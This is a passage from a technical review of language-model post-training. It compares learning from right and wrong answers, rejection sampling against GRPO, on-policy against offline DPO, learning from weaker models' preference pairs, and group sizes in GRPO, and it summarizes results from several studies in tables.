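On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, positive-only training raised accuracy on a single attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original. Negative-only training reached a similar accuracy on one attempt. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat the original model, while PPO and GRPO generally fell below it. Training on right answers as well as wrong ones therefore seems to have lowered pass@k for large $k$.

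This is odd because, by the earlier proof about average scores, the two halves have the same average gradient when the samples are fresh and there is no division by length. The difference must therefore come from noise, from taking several updates on each batch, or from details such as dividing by length.

Noise is a plausible explanation. For a habit unrelated to correctness, the average squared weight is the pass rate, $p$, in positive-only training and $1-p$ in negative-only training. By this measure, positive-only training is nine times as noisy as negative-only training at a pass rate of 90%, and the ratio is reversed at 10%. In line with this, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the two worked about equally well on tasks where the model was already strong, but that positive-only training did consistently better on logic tasks where the model was weak. Zhu and colleagues' result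 may therefore not carry over to tasks that the model can barely do.

Zhu and colleagues' runs all used the same problems and the same number of rollouts, but trained on different numbers of answers. Each batch had 1,024 problems and 8,192 rollouts. At a pass rate of 90%, the positive-only run would train on about 7,400 rollouts and the negative-only run on about 800. The negative-only run did well even though it trained on fewer answers when pass rates were high.

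Zhu and colleagues kept the right answers in training but gave the wrong ones more weight than plain REINFORCE does, and got better pass@k overall than with PPO or GRPO. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, caution that training on wrong answers may have a different effect when right ones are present. They found that the negative updates in PPO and GRPO mainly offset the positive ones, and they report gains in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use from changing the balance between the two during training.

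### Negative examples on multiple-choice tests

Some of the largest reported gains come from an experiment that used no negative gradient. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) used ordinary SFT to train two add-ons to a language model, the first on questions with correct answers and the second on questions with wrong answers. The combined system, Likra, scores each answer option by its log-likelihood under the first minus its log-likelihood under the second, and picks the highest-scoring one.

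Likra was tested on ARC, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a short text.

| Model | Test | Before | SFT | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6% | 83.6% | 95.7% |
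| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the gain came quickly. On ARC, going from 64 to 128 negative examples raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the correct examples in SFT added less than one point. A version of Likra that replaced the add-on trained on correct answers with the model before fine-tuning, and so trained only on wrong answers, did about as well as the full version. So Likra's lead isn't explained by its training on twice as many examples as SFT, counting both kinds.

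Hamdan and Yuret conclude that training on wrong answers helps the model use knowledge it already has, but their other results suggest that something simpler also contributes. Accuracy on the science questions still reached about 70%, above SFT, when they trained the second add-on with unrelated HellaSwag answers. Subtracting a second likelihood may partly correct for options that are likely text regardless of the question. The second add-on may also learn what test-writers' wrong options look like, especially on HellaSwag, where a machine wrote the wrong endings.

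The gains also don't transfer directly to contrastive fine-tuning, because the wrong answers came from the tests rather than from the model, and Likra can't easily generate text. The study gives stronger evidence that models can learn to recognize wrong answers from few examples than that they will stop writing them.

### How close rejection sampling comes to GRPO

Imitation works much better when the model trains repeatedly on fresh, filtered samples. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with several reinforcement-learning methods on about 860,000 mathematics problems. They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate of every method. GRPO and the rejection-sampling methods drew four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration.

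The basic imitative method, RAFT, repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh samples. RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratios and clipping. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
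| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model, and RAFT++ was ahead on one of the three benchmarks with Qwen. GRPO beat plain RAFT by 4.0 points on the Qwen model, but 3.8 of those points came from the importance ratios and clipping that RAFT++ adds to RAFT without using wrong answers. Comparing GRPO with simple rejection sampling may therefore make gains from ratios and clipping look like gains from contrasting right and wrong answers.

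RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, so that the model explored fewer solutions. On the Llama model, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept entropy more stable and improved the later results, which suggests that training on wrong answers is not the only way to preserve variety.

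REINFORCE used more answers than RAFT++ and still did worse. This version gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, the update only lowers the probability of all four. At a pass rate of 10%, this happens on 66% of problems. Removing these problems from each batch raised the Llama model's training reward more than any other single change Xiong and colleagues tested. Removing the problems with four right answers did little. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds and matches GRPO.

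Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because of this filtering, which GRPO does automatically by giving uniform groups an advantage of zero. But subtracting the group's average reward also gives uniform groups zero weight, and in their experiments that did not raise the training reward, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Filtering may also have made the updates larger, because they were averaged over fewer answers. They tested one model and measured reward during training, so the explanation remains uncertain.

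The small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results of positive-only training in Zhu and colleagues' study. Xiong and colleagues measured average accuracy per attempt, which doesn't show whether a model has lost alternative solutions. They also used a much larger problem set. At 1,024 problems per batch, theirs repeats about every 840 batches, while Zhu and colleagues' repeats about every seven. Repeatedly reinforcing the same solved problems would plausibly reduce the variety of a model's solutions faster.

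*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used imitation to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. The method starts from GRPO with a reward of 1 for correct answers within a length limit. Removing the KL penalty and the normalization within groups reduces it to SFT on the model's own short, correct answers.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the supervised method cut the average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%. LASER, a reinforcement-learning method, scored 59.8% but used 4,909 tokens. L1, another reinforcement-learning method, scored 57.8% and used 2,268 tokens. On the 7B model, the supervised method and LASER both scored 72.8%, but the supervised method used 2,454 tokens and LASER used 3,660. The original 7B model scored 73.3% and used 8,199 tokens.

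Zhao and colleagues also report that their method uses about half as much GPU memory as reinforcement learning. After training, the 1.5B model solved 73.6% of problems at least once in several attempts, compared with 73.5% before, so positive-only training does not always make a model lose alternative solutions. But the competing methods also use different rewards, so the results can't isolate the effect of training on wrong answers.

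### Better supervised losses

Plain SFT is an easy baseline to beat, and two other lines of work try to improve on it without judged pairs of answers. *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual labelled answers and uses samples from the model before fine-tuning as negative examples. The loss trains the model to score the labelled answer above other possible answers. This is also contrastive training, but it needs no judge because it assumes the model's own samples are likely to be worse.

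Guo and colleagues report that the method consistently beats SFT on labelled answers and roughly matches or beats SFT followed by preference optimization. The comparison with SFT uses the same labelled data, so it measures what the model's own samples add, though generating them takes extra computation. The method could hurt performance if those samples were often as good as the labelled answers.

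Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, use no negative examples. Suppose a problem has two right answers and one wrong one, and an expert writes either right answer with equal probability. One policy matches the expert's probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Another gives 5/8 to the answer the expert happened to write, 1/8 to the other right answer and 1/4 to the wrong one. The second policy has a lower SFT loss because it gives the expert's written answer a higher probability, even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

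Dhanakshirur and colleagues address this by adding an entropy penalty to the SFT loss. The first policy has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 0.90, so a strong enough penalty makes the loss lower for the first. They report consistent gains over plain SFT on mathematics and programming, with no additional samples.

Some of the advantage of contrastive training over plain SFT might therefore come from concentrating probability on fewer answers, which doesn't require knowing which ones are wrong. However, lower entropy may have drawbacks, since it accompanied slower progress in Xiong and colleagues' experiments and worse pass@k in Zhu and colleagues'.

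### What imitating wrong solutions teaches

Wrong solutions can also be useful examples to imitate. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built two training sets from an open dataset of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces. Each had 19,000 solutions to the same problems, but one contained only solutions with right final answers and the other only those with wrong ones. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set and tested it on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

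| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong solutions | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuned on right solutions | 52.8% | 39.4% |

The first row isn't a true starting point, because fine-tuning began from the base model rather than the Instruct version. The comparison between right and wrong solutions is much better controlled, but the wrong solutions may still have given the model more text to learn from, since Yang and colleagues note that wrong answers are typically longer.

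The likely explanation is that the wrong solutions still show how a stronger model reasons. They contain checks, corrections and changes of approach, and many of their steps are sound. The result is mainly about learning from a stronger model, so it doesn't imply that a model would gain as much from imitating its own mistakes. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a similar finding by Tian and colleagues, who trained directly on wrong reasoning and improved results on tasks outside the training domain.

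Contrastive training usually lowers the probability of every token in a wrong solution, including those in useful steps. Yang and colleagues examined this problem in a second experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that had already learned long reasoning. It answered 2,069 questions 32 times each, giving 66,208 solutions, of which 14,896 were wrong. The researchers then used each method to train the model on this fixed set. The comparison included DPO, an offline version of GRPO, TOPR and BCPG. TOPR limits further reductions in the probability of wrong answers that have already become unlikely, while BCPG subtracts the group's average reward and penalizes drift from the starting model. The average in the table also covers MATH500 and LiveCodeBench.

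| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.6 | 49.6 | 66.1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 62.9 | 50.8 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 69.8 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| Offline GRPO | 70.5 | 50.9 | 66.6 |
| TOPR | 69.8 | 52.7 | 67.1 |
| BCPG | 70.5 | 52.0 | 67.4 |
| BCPG with credit for sound steps | 72.2 | 54.4 | 68.5 |

All the methods that used wrong answers beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by 1.2 to 3.8 points. But one of them, DPO, still ended below the starting model, as did rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen many of the questions with better solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and that rejection-sampling fine-tuning replaced those with the model's own weaker ones.

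The training settings also differed. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used three times the peak learning rate of the other methods and a batch size of 64 instead of 512. If each pass covered every eligible solution once, it made about 4,800 updates, compared with about 1,000 for offline GRPO. A lower learning rate and fewer updates might have harmed the model less, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of training on wrong answers.

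The comparison in the last row of the table is more closely controlled, because both versions of BCPG used the same solutions and the same basic loss. Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a step-level reward model look for sound steps in the wrong solutions, and halved the penalty on steps that both accepted. This raised BCPG's average by 1.0 point and its AIME 2025 score by 2.4, but required the extra labelling.

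## Must the answers come from the model being trained?

Answers from other sources can improve a model, but fresh answers from the model itself usually work better. The negative gradient shows why. Suppose the model answers "What is 47 + 38?" with 85 at a probability of 0.30, 75 at 0.36, 84 at 0.10 and something else at 0.24. If we treat these as four answers with independent logits and take one step against 75, the most likely wrong answer, with a learning rate of 1, the probability of 85 rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The same step against 9,000, which the model would never write, leaves 85 at 0.30 and raises 75 to 0.39, because such a step raises the most likely answer most.

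As training makes 9,000 even less likely, DPO can still reduce the weight of a pair like 85 over 9,000 as if the pair were nearly solved, although nobody using the model would notice a difference. Mistakes also become less useful for training as the model changes. Once training has made 75 rare, 84 may become the most common error, and more pairs that reject 75 do little to reduce it.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more of its comparisons than the model currently implies. The size of the change is proportional to how often the answer appears in the data, so the probability of an answer that never appears does not change. The proof leaves out the effect that changing one answer's probability has on similar answers, which they observed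 in their experiment.

### From stored pairs to fresh ones

Collecting all the pairs before training takes the fewest resources. Many machines can generate answers in parallel, people can judge them, and training never has to wait for new pairs. In iterative DPO, the developer trains on the whole dataset, has the new model answer the prompts again, and repeats. Each round requires generating and judging a new dataset. Fully online training samples new answers after every update. Generation then has to keep pace with training, the machines that generate answers need new weights after each step, and the judge has to be automatic because people can't label pairs that fast.

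Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put these arrangements on one scale by varying how many updates they made before refreshing the model that generates the answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where an automatic checker evaluated the answers, and on chat, where a reward model did. The chat scores in the table use GPT-4o as the judge.

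| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
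| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on all four tests. Both versions trained on Llama's own answers, but the offline answers were all generated before training began, so the gap reflects the answers' age rather than their source. Generating new answers every 100 updates was enough to close the gap on mathematics. On Arena-Hard, DPO with new answers every 10 updates was still 7 points behind the online version, though the difference was less than 2 points with GPT-4 Turbo as a second judge. Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly on mathematics and neither was consistently ahead on chat, so the freshness of the answers mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

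Occasional refreshes are also easier to engineer, because generation and training can alternate. For this reason, *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins.

### Fresh samples and the negative gradient together

Tajwar and colleagues found that combining on-policy sampling with a negative gradient works better than using either alone. In their ten-token task, IPO on fresh pairs beat both IPO on stored pairs, which has only the negative gradient, and on-policy reward-weighted regression, which has only the fresh samples. On-policy DPO was the fastest and best method in the two tasks that reward very short answers, ahead of offline DPO and PPO. Their explanation is that sampling finds better answers and the contrastive loss quickly moves probability to them. The earlier proof about average scores implies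 that a negative gradient on fresh samples mainly speeds up training and reduces noise, which explains the faster convergence better than the higher final reward.

The researchers measured the harm from staleness by sampling between 64 and 256 answers at once while keeping each update at 64 answers. At 256, the last update used answers from a model three updates old. Staleness slowed PPO's progress when the best answers were much shorter than the model's usual ones, but made no significant difference when the model already often produced answers of the best length. Taking eight gradient steps on each sample did not hurt PPO, which the researchers attribute to its limits on off-policy updates. Imitating the best samples worked better with two steps per sample, but too many steps made it worse.

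A few updates between refreshes slowed PPO in one experiment, while DPO tolerated 100 in another. How far the policy moves between refreshes is probably a better measure of staleness than the number of updates. That distance depends on the learning rate and on how unusual the good answers are.

### Why coverage improves during training

A sampling policy has good coverage if it often writes the kinds of answers that the best policy would write. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how coverage changes during on-policy DPO. Let $r$ be the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the best policy, and let $C(r)$ be the cost of imperfect coverage. Roughly, $C(r)$ is how many times more pairs the developer needs when sampling from the current policy instead of the best one. In the worst case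 it can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. If we leave out constants, training on $n$ pairs brings the policy to a new distance $r'$ with

$$r'^2 \approx \frac{C(r)}{n}$$

The first batch brings the policy closer to the best one, which lowers $C$ and makes the next batch more informative. Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the starting distance is 5, each round uses 2,200 pairs, and the formula is exact. The distance falls to 3.2 after the first round, then to 0.50, 0.035 and 0.022 after the next three. If all 8,800 pairs came from the starting model, the distance would fall only to 1.6.

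Their formal result compares the number of pairs needed to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With $R$ as a bound on the starting distance, and again without constants and minor factors, the numbers are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Offline training pays for poor coverage and high precision multiplied together, while on-policy training pays for them almost separately. The result assumes that:

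- the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly;
- the policy is a softmax over a fixed set of features, like the two-feature toy model above, and some setting of its weights gives the best policy;
- the best policy's answers vary along every feature;
- rewards are bounded, and coverage worsens with distance in a regular way;
- each batch is large enough to overcome the starting model's poor coverage.

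The offline bound also describes a worst case, in which the starting policy is unfavourable. $C(R)$ appears in both formulas because even on-policy training has to draw its first batch from the starting model. If that model almost never writes a good answer, neither method will improve it much.

Kim, Yun and colleagues tested the prediction on summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. On-policy DPO kept improving the model over five rounds, while five passes over the first round's pairs stopped helping early and then made the model worse. This comparison favors on-policy training more than the theorem does, because the on-policy run used five times as many labelled pairs. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 32.0% to 45.4% after three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three offline passes.

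### Where repeated rounds lead

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every answer can appear in the data, DPO has the same best policy whichever answers the developer samples. Sampling then affects only how quickly training gets there. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the samples also help determine the destination. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work this out for IPO and find similar behaviour in DPO. In this report's notation, IPO's best policy is

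$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w_\mu(y)/\beta}$$

where $w_\mu(y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ beats an answer drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$. An answer's final probability therefore depends on its opponents.

Suppose raters prefer short answers to thorough ones, thorough ones to witty ones, and witty ones to short ones, each 70% of the time. The reference model gives all three the same probability, and $\beta = 0.1$. If 80% of the sampled answers are thorough and the rest are split evenly, short answers win most often, and IPO gives them a probability of 0.76. The next round samples from this new policy, so most of the sampled answers are short, and the probability of witty answers rises to 0.67. A round later, thorough answers are the most likely, at 0.54. Chen and colleagues prove that such a cycle doesn't converge when $\beta$ is small and sampling is heavily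 on-policy. In this example, doubling $\beta$ or drawing half of the samples from a fixed source would guarantee convergence.

When preferences are consistent, the danger is that the model concentrates on a few answers. Suppose A and B are good answers with rewards of 1 and 0, C is a bad one with a reward of −5, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A and B both beat C almost every time, so comparisons with C barely separate A from B. IPO with $\beta = 0.1$ makes A about 1.3 times as likely as B if 90% of the samples are C, but 8 times as likely if only 10% are. As training makes good answers more common, training on the model's own samples therefore makes the next policy favor the best answers more strongly.

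Replacing the reference model with the newest policy after every round makes the concentration much stronger. Kim, Yun and colleagues point out that $K$ such rounds, each solved perfectly, are equivalent to a single round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for the answer 85 and 0 for any other, the probability of 85 rises from 0.30 to 0.54 after one round and 0.98 after five. This concentration is useful in arithmetic but harmful for requests with many good answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference model. This prevents complete collapse, but Chen and colleagues show that the policy can still become very concentrated if $\beta$ is small.

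The practical evidence for these failures is limited. Chen and colleagues simulated the updates on sets of four rated answers without training a language model. They chose a rating criterion at random for each pair, which makes cycles more likely. The chat experiments by Kim, Yun and colleagues included REBEL, a method that does replace its reference model each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. The fall is small, and the setting that corresponds to $\beta$ also changed between rounds.

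### Pairs from weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes. In their simplest test, they counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer before training and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1. DPO had taught the model to use more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either example.

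They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The larger model's answer always counted as the better one, so no judge looked at the answers. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, gave 63.0.

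Qwen 3B averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the Tülu model before DPO. But it scores 63.1 on MATH, where the Tülu model started at 31.2, so good chosen answers may explain some of the improvement there. Two other results are harder to explain this way. Training the Tülu model to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's answers to Llama 3.2 1B's raised its GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the 3B model itself scores only 75.7. And when Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The effect is small, but no chosen answer in that experiment was better than what the model could already write.

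They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Training on the two teachers' labels moves the student's parameters along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the difference between the better teacher's parameters and the worse one's, with both scaled to the same length. This difference points partly towards the truth whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however inaccurate both are. The student improves unless the rest of the difference reinforces its existing errors, which is unlikely when there are many parameters. With more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of teacher pairs that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

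A gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers is not always enough to improve the model. Training the Tülu model to prefer answers from the 72B Qwen model over answers from the 32B or 14B versions made it worse, and the likelihoods of both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was lowering the likelihood of rejected answers that were better than the model's own. In the other datasets, larger gaps helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale.

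In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions from s1-7B, a reasoning model, to solutions from the smaller s1-3B. The trained model performed similarly to one trained with DPO on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with checked answers, while SFT on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron-8B worse. Taking the preferred solutions from stronger models barely changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved performance on science and programming.

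### Starting the model's answers for it

Outside answers can also be better than anything the model writes, but they are unlike its own. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep the quality without the mismatch. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first few tokens of an answer, and the model in training continues from there. The developer samples five such answers per prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a pair. In one example, the model in training refused to describe a specific event, but told a detailed story when the stronger model supplied the opening "A few years ago".

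| Source of pairs | Average reward | Consistency with the model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| The model itself | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Mixed, by InCo-DPO | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

These results are for DPO on Gemma-2-9B. The consistency score measures how likely the answers' tokens are under the model, compared with its typical confidence. A prefix of two to ten tokens gave the best results and brought the reward close to that of Qwen's complete answers. Wang and colleagues also sampled the continuations at a lower temperature to keep them closer to what the model would normally write. But they tuned the learning rate and prefix length for their own method, while the on-policy runs used recommended settings. Some of the 3.5-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 may therefore come from tuning.

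Using only outside data worked best in one of their experiments, where pairs from Qwen worked much better for a lightly trained Mistral 7B model than the model's own. They suggest that the mismatch matters less before extensive post-training, but they didn't vary the amount of post-training to test this.

### Which findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies making different comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues compared old and new answers from the same model. For their main result, Geng and colleagues compared two stored datasets built with other models. This result shows that good pairs don't require strong models or an expensive judge, but it doesn't show how much fresh sampling would have added.

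How often the starting model already writes good answers explains more of it. If it writes them often, slightly stale samples do little harm. If it writes them occasionally, fresh samples let training build on each improvement. If it never writes them, sampling won't produce them, and the developer has to bring them in from outside. The Allen Institute did this for Olmo 3 with reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, and InCo-DPO does it by taking an answer's first few tokens from an outside source.

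Results on reversed preferences are harder to reconcile. Geng and colleagues found that reversing the preference removed the gain and left the model slightly worse than before. Lee and colleagues paired Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems in all four combinations of right and wrong. Training on any of the four raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the pairs preferred a wrong solution to a right one. The wrong solutions may still have been better reasoned, or part of the gain may not depend on which solution DPO prefers.

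## How many answers should be sampled, and which should be compared?

GRPO learns from a prompt only if the sampled group contains both right and wrong answers. If the pass rate is $p$ and the $G$ answers are independent draws, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
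|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal, because the baseline is the group's own average and every advantage is zero. With a baseline from outside the group, such as PPO's value model, eight wrong answers would still provide a signal. If that model predicted a pass rate of 10%, each wrong answer would have an advantage of −0.1.

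Larger groups don't always make better use of samples. Suppose a developer can sample 512 answers per update and every prompt has a 10% pass rate. On average, 46 of 256 pairs will contain both correct and wrong answers, compared with 36 of 64 groups of eight and 26 of 32 groups of 16. The mixed pairs cover more prompts, but they contain only 46 wrong answers, while the mixed groups of 16 contain about 366.

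Real prompts also vary in difficulty, which limits how much a larger group helps. In *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains agents on software-engineering tasks, going from four rollouts to eight raised the share of mixed groups from 49.4% to 55.3% and produced only modest gains. If every task had a pass rate of about 16%, the share would have risen to 74%. The model must therefore have solved many tasks almost always or almost never. On about 23% of tasks, it failed every time while a teacher model succeeded at least half the time, and doubling the group size barely changed that figure.

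### Two answers or sixteen?

Wu and colleagues tested groups of two answers, the smallest possible, in a method they call 2-GRPO. They compared it with groups of 16 on three models, training each for ten passes over 7,500 math problems. Every update used 512 rollouts, either two for each of 256 problems or 16 for each of 32. The noise in an update depends on the total number of rollouts, so adding problems can compensate for smaller groups. Ten passes with pairs took an eighth as many updates, so the researchers raised the learning rate eightfold for those runs.

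The table shows averages across five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the average over 32 attempts per problem, and pass@32 is the share of problems solved in at least one of those attempts.

| Model and training problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy, 2 / 16 | Pass@32, 2 / 16 | Hours, 2 / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 / 34.3 | 54.5 / 55.6 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 / 39.9 | 57.8 / 56.2 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
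| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 / 43.8 | 61.7 / 63.6 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 / 35.9 | 55.1 / 55.6 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 / 42.9 | 59.7 / 57.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that 2-GRPO kept 98.1% of 16-GRPO's average performance with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. But the 98.1% includes accuracy the models already had before training. Averaged over the five runs, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.3% with pairs and to 39.4% with groups of 16, so pairs achieved about 94% of the gain, which is still very good for an eighth of the rollouts.

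The worst result for pairs is the DeepSeek model's pass@32 on AIME 2025, which was 46.8 with pairs and 56.4 with groups of 16. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap is about three problems. On the same test, the 7B Qwen model trained on MATH did 4.6 points better with pairs. Over all the runs, average pass@32 was nearly identical, at 57.7 and 57.8.

Two attempts are unlikely to solve a hard problem, but Wu and colleagues argue that eight pairs, spread over eight visits to the problem, are at least as likely to include a right answer as 16 attempts at once, provided that the pass rate never falls below its starting value. The argument is sound when the total number of attempts is equal, but in their experiment it wasn't. Over ten passes, each problem got 20 attempts with pairs and 160 with groups of 16. At a constant pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one right answer is 18% with 20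 attempts and 80% with 160. The proof therefore supports spending a fixed budget on pairs, but it doesn't show that cutting the budget by seven eighths is harmless on hard problems.

Their other experiments support the same conclusion. When they tried group sizes of two, four and eight with the number of passes fixed, training reward increased with the total number of rollouts. In a longer run on MATH, a version of 2-GRPO that replaced its uniform pairs with new samples did better than 16-GRPO in less time.

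Group size also changes how much each prompt counts. A mixed pair always has advantages of +1 and −1, so dividing by the standard deviation can't adjust for difficulty within a pair. Wu and colleagues show that for a prompt with pass rate $p$, a right answer's advantage averages $1-p$ and a wrong answer's averages $-p$ over many pairs, including those where both answers are right or both are wrong. These are the weights of Dr. GRPO, so pairs give hard prompts less weight than very large groups do, even apart from how often they include a right answer. Groups of 16 fall in between, giving a prompt with a 10% pass rate about 53% as much weight as one with a 50% pass rate.

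Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They prove that groups with both right and wrong answers give too little weight to right answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. For example, a right answer to a prompt with a 10% pass rate should score 0.9 above the true pass rate, but in a mixed pair it scores only 0.5 above the group's average. That margin averages 0.79 in mixed groups of eight and 0.84 in mixed groups of 16.

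However, the proof covers only mixed groups, and the bias disappears once uniform groups are counted as zeros. Before the division by the standard deviation, only a harmless constant factor remains, because the group average includes each answer's own reward. Yang and colleagues' remedy, which gives hard prompts more weight based on the model's recent record, did improve results on five mathematics benchmarks, but the gain may come from emphasizing hard prompts rather than from removing a bias.

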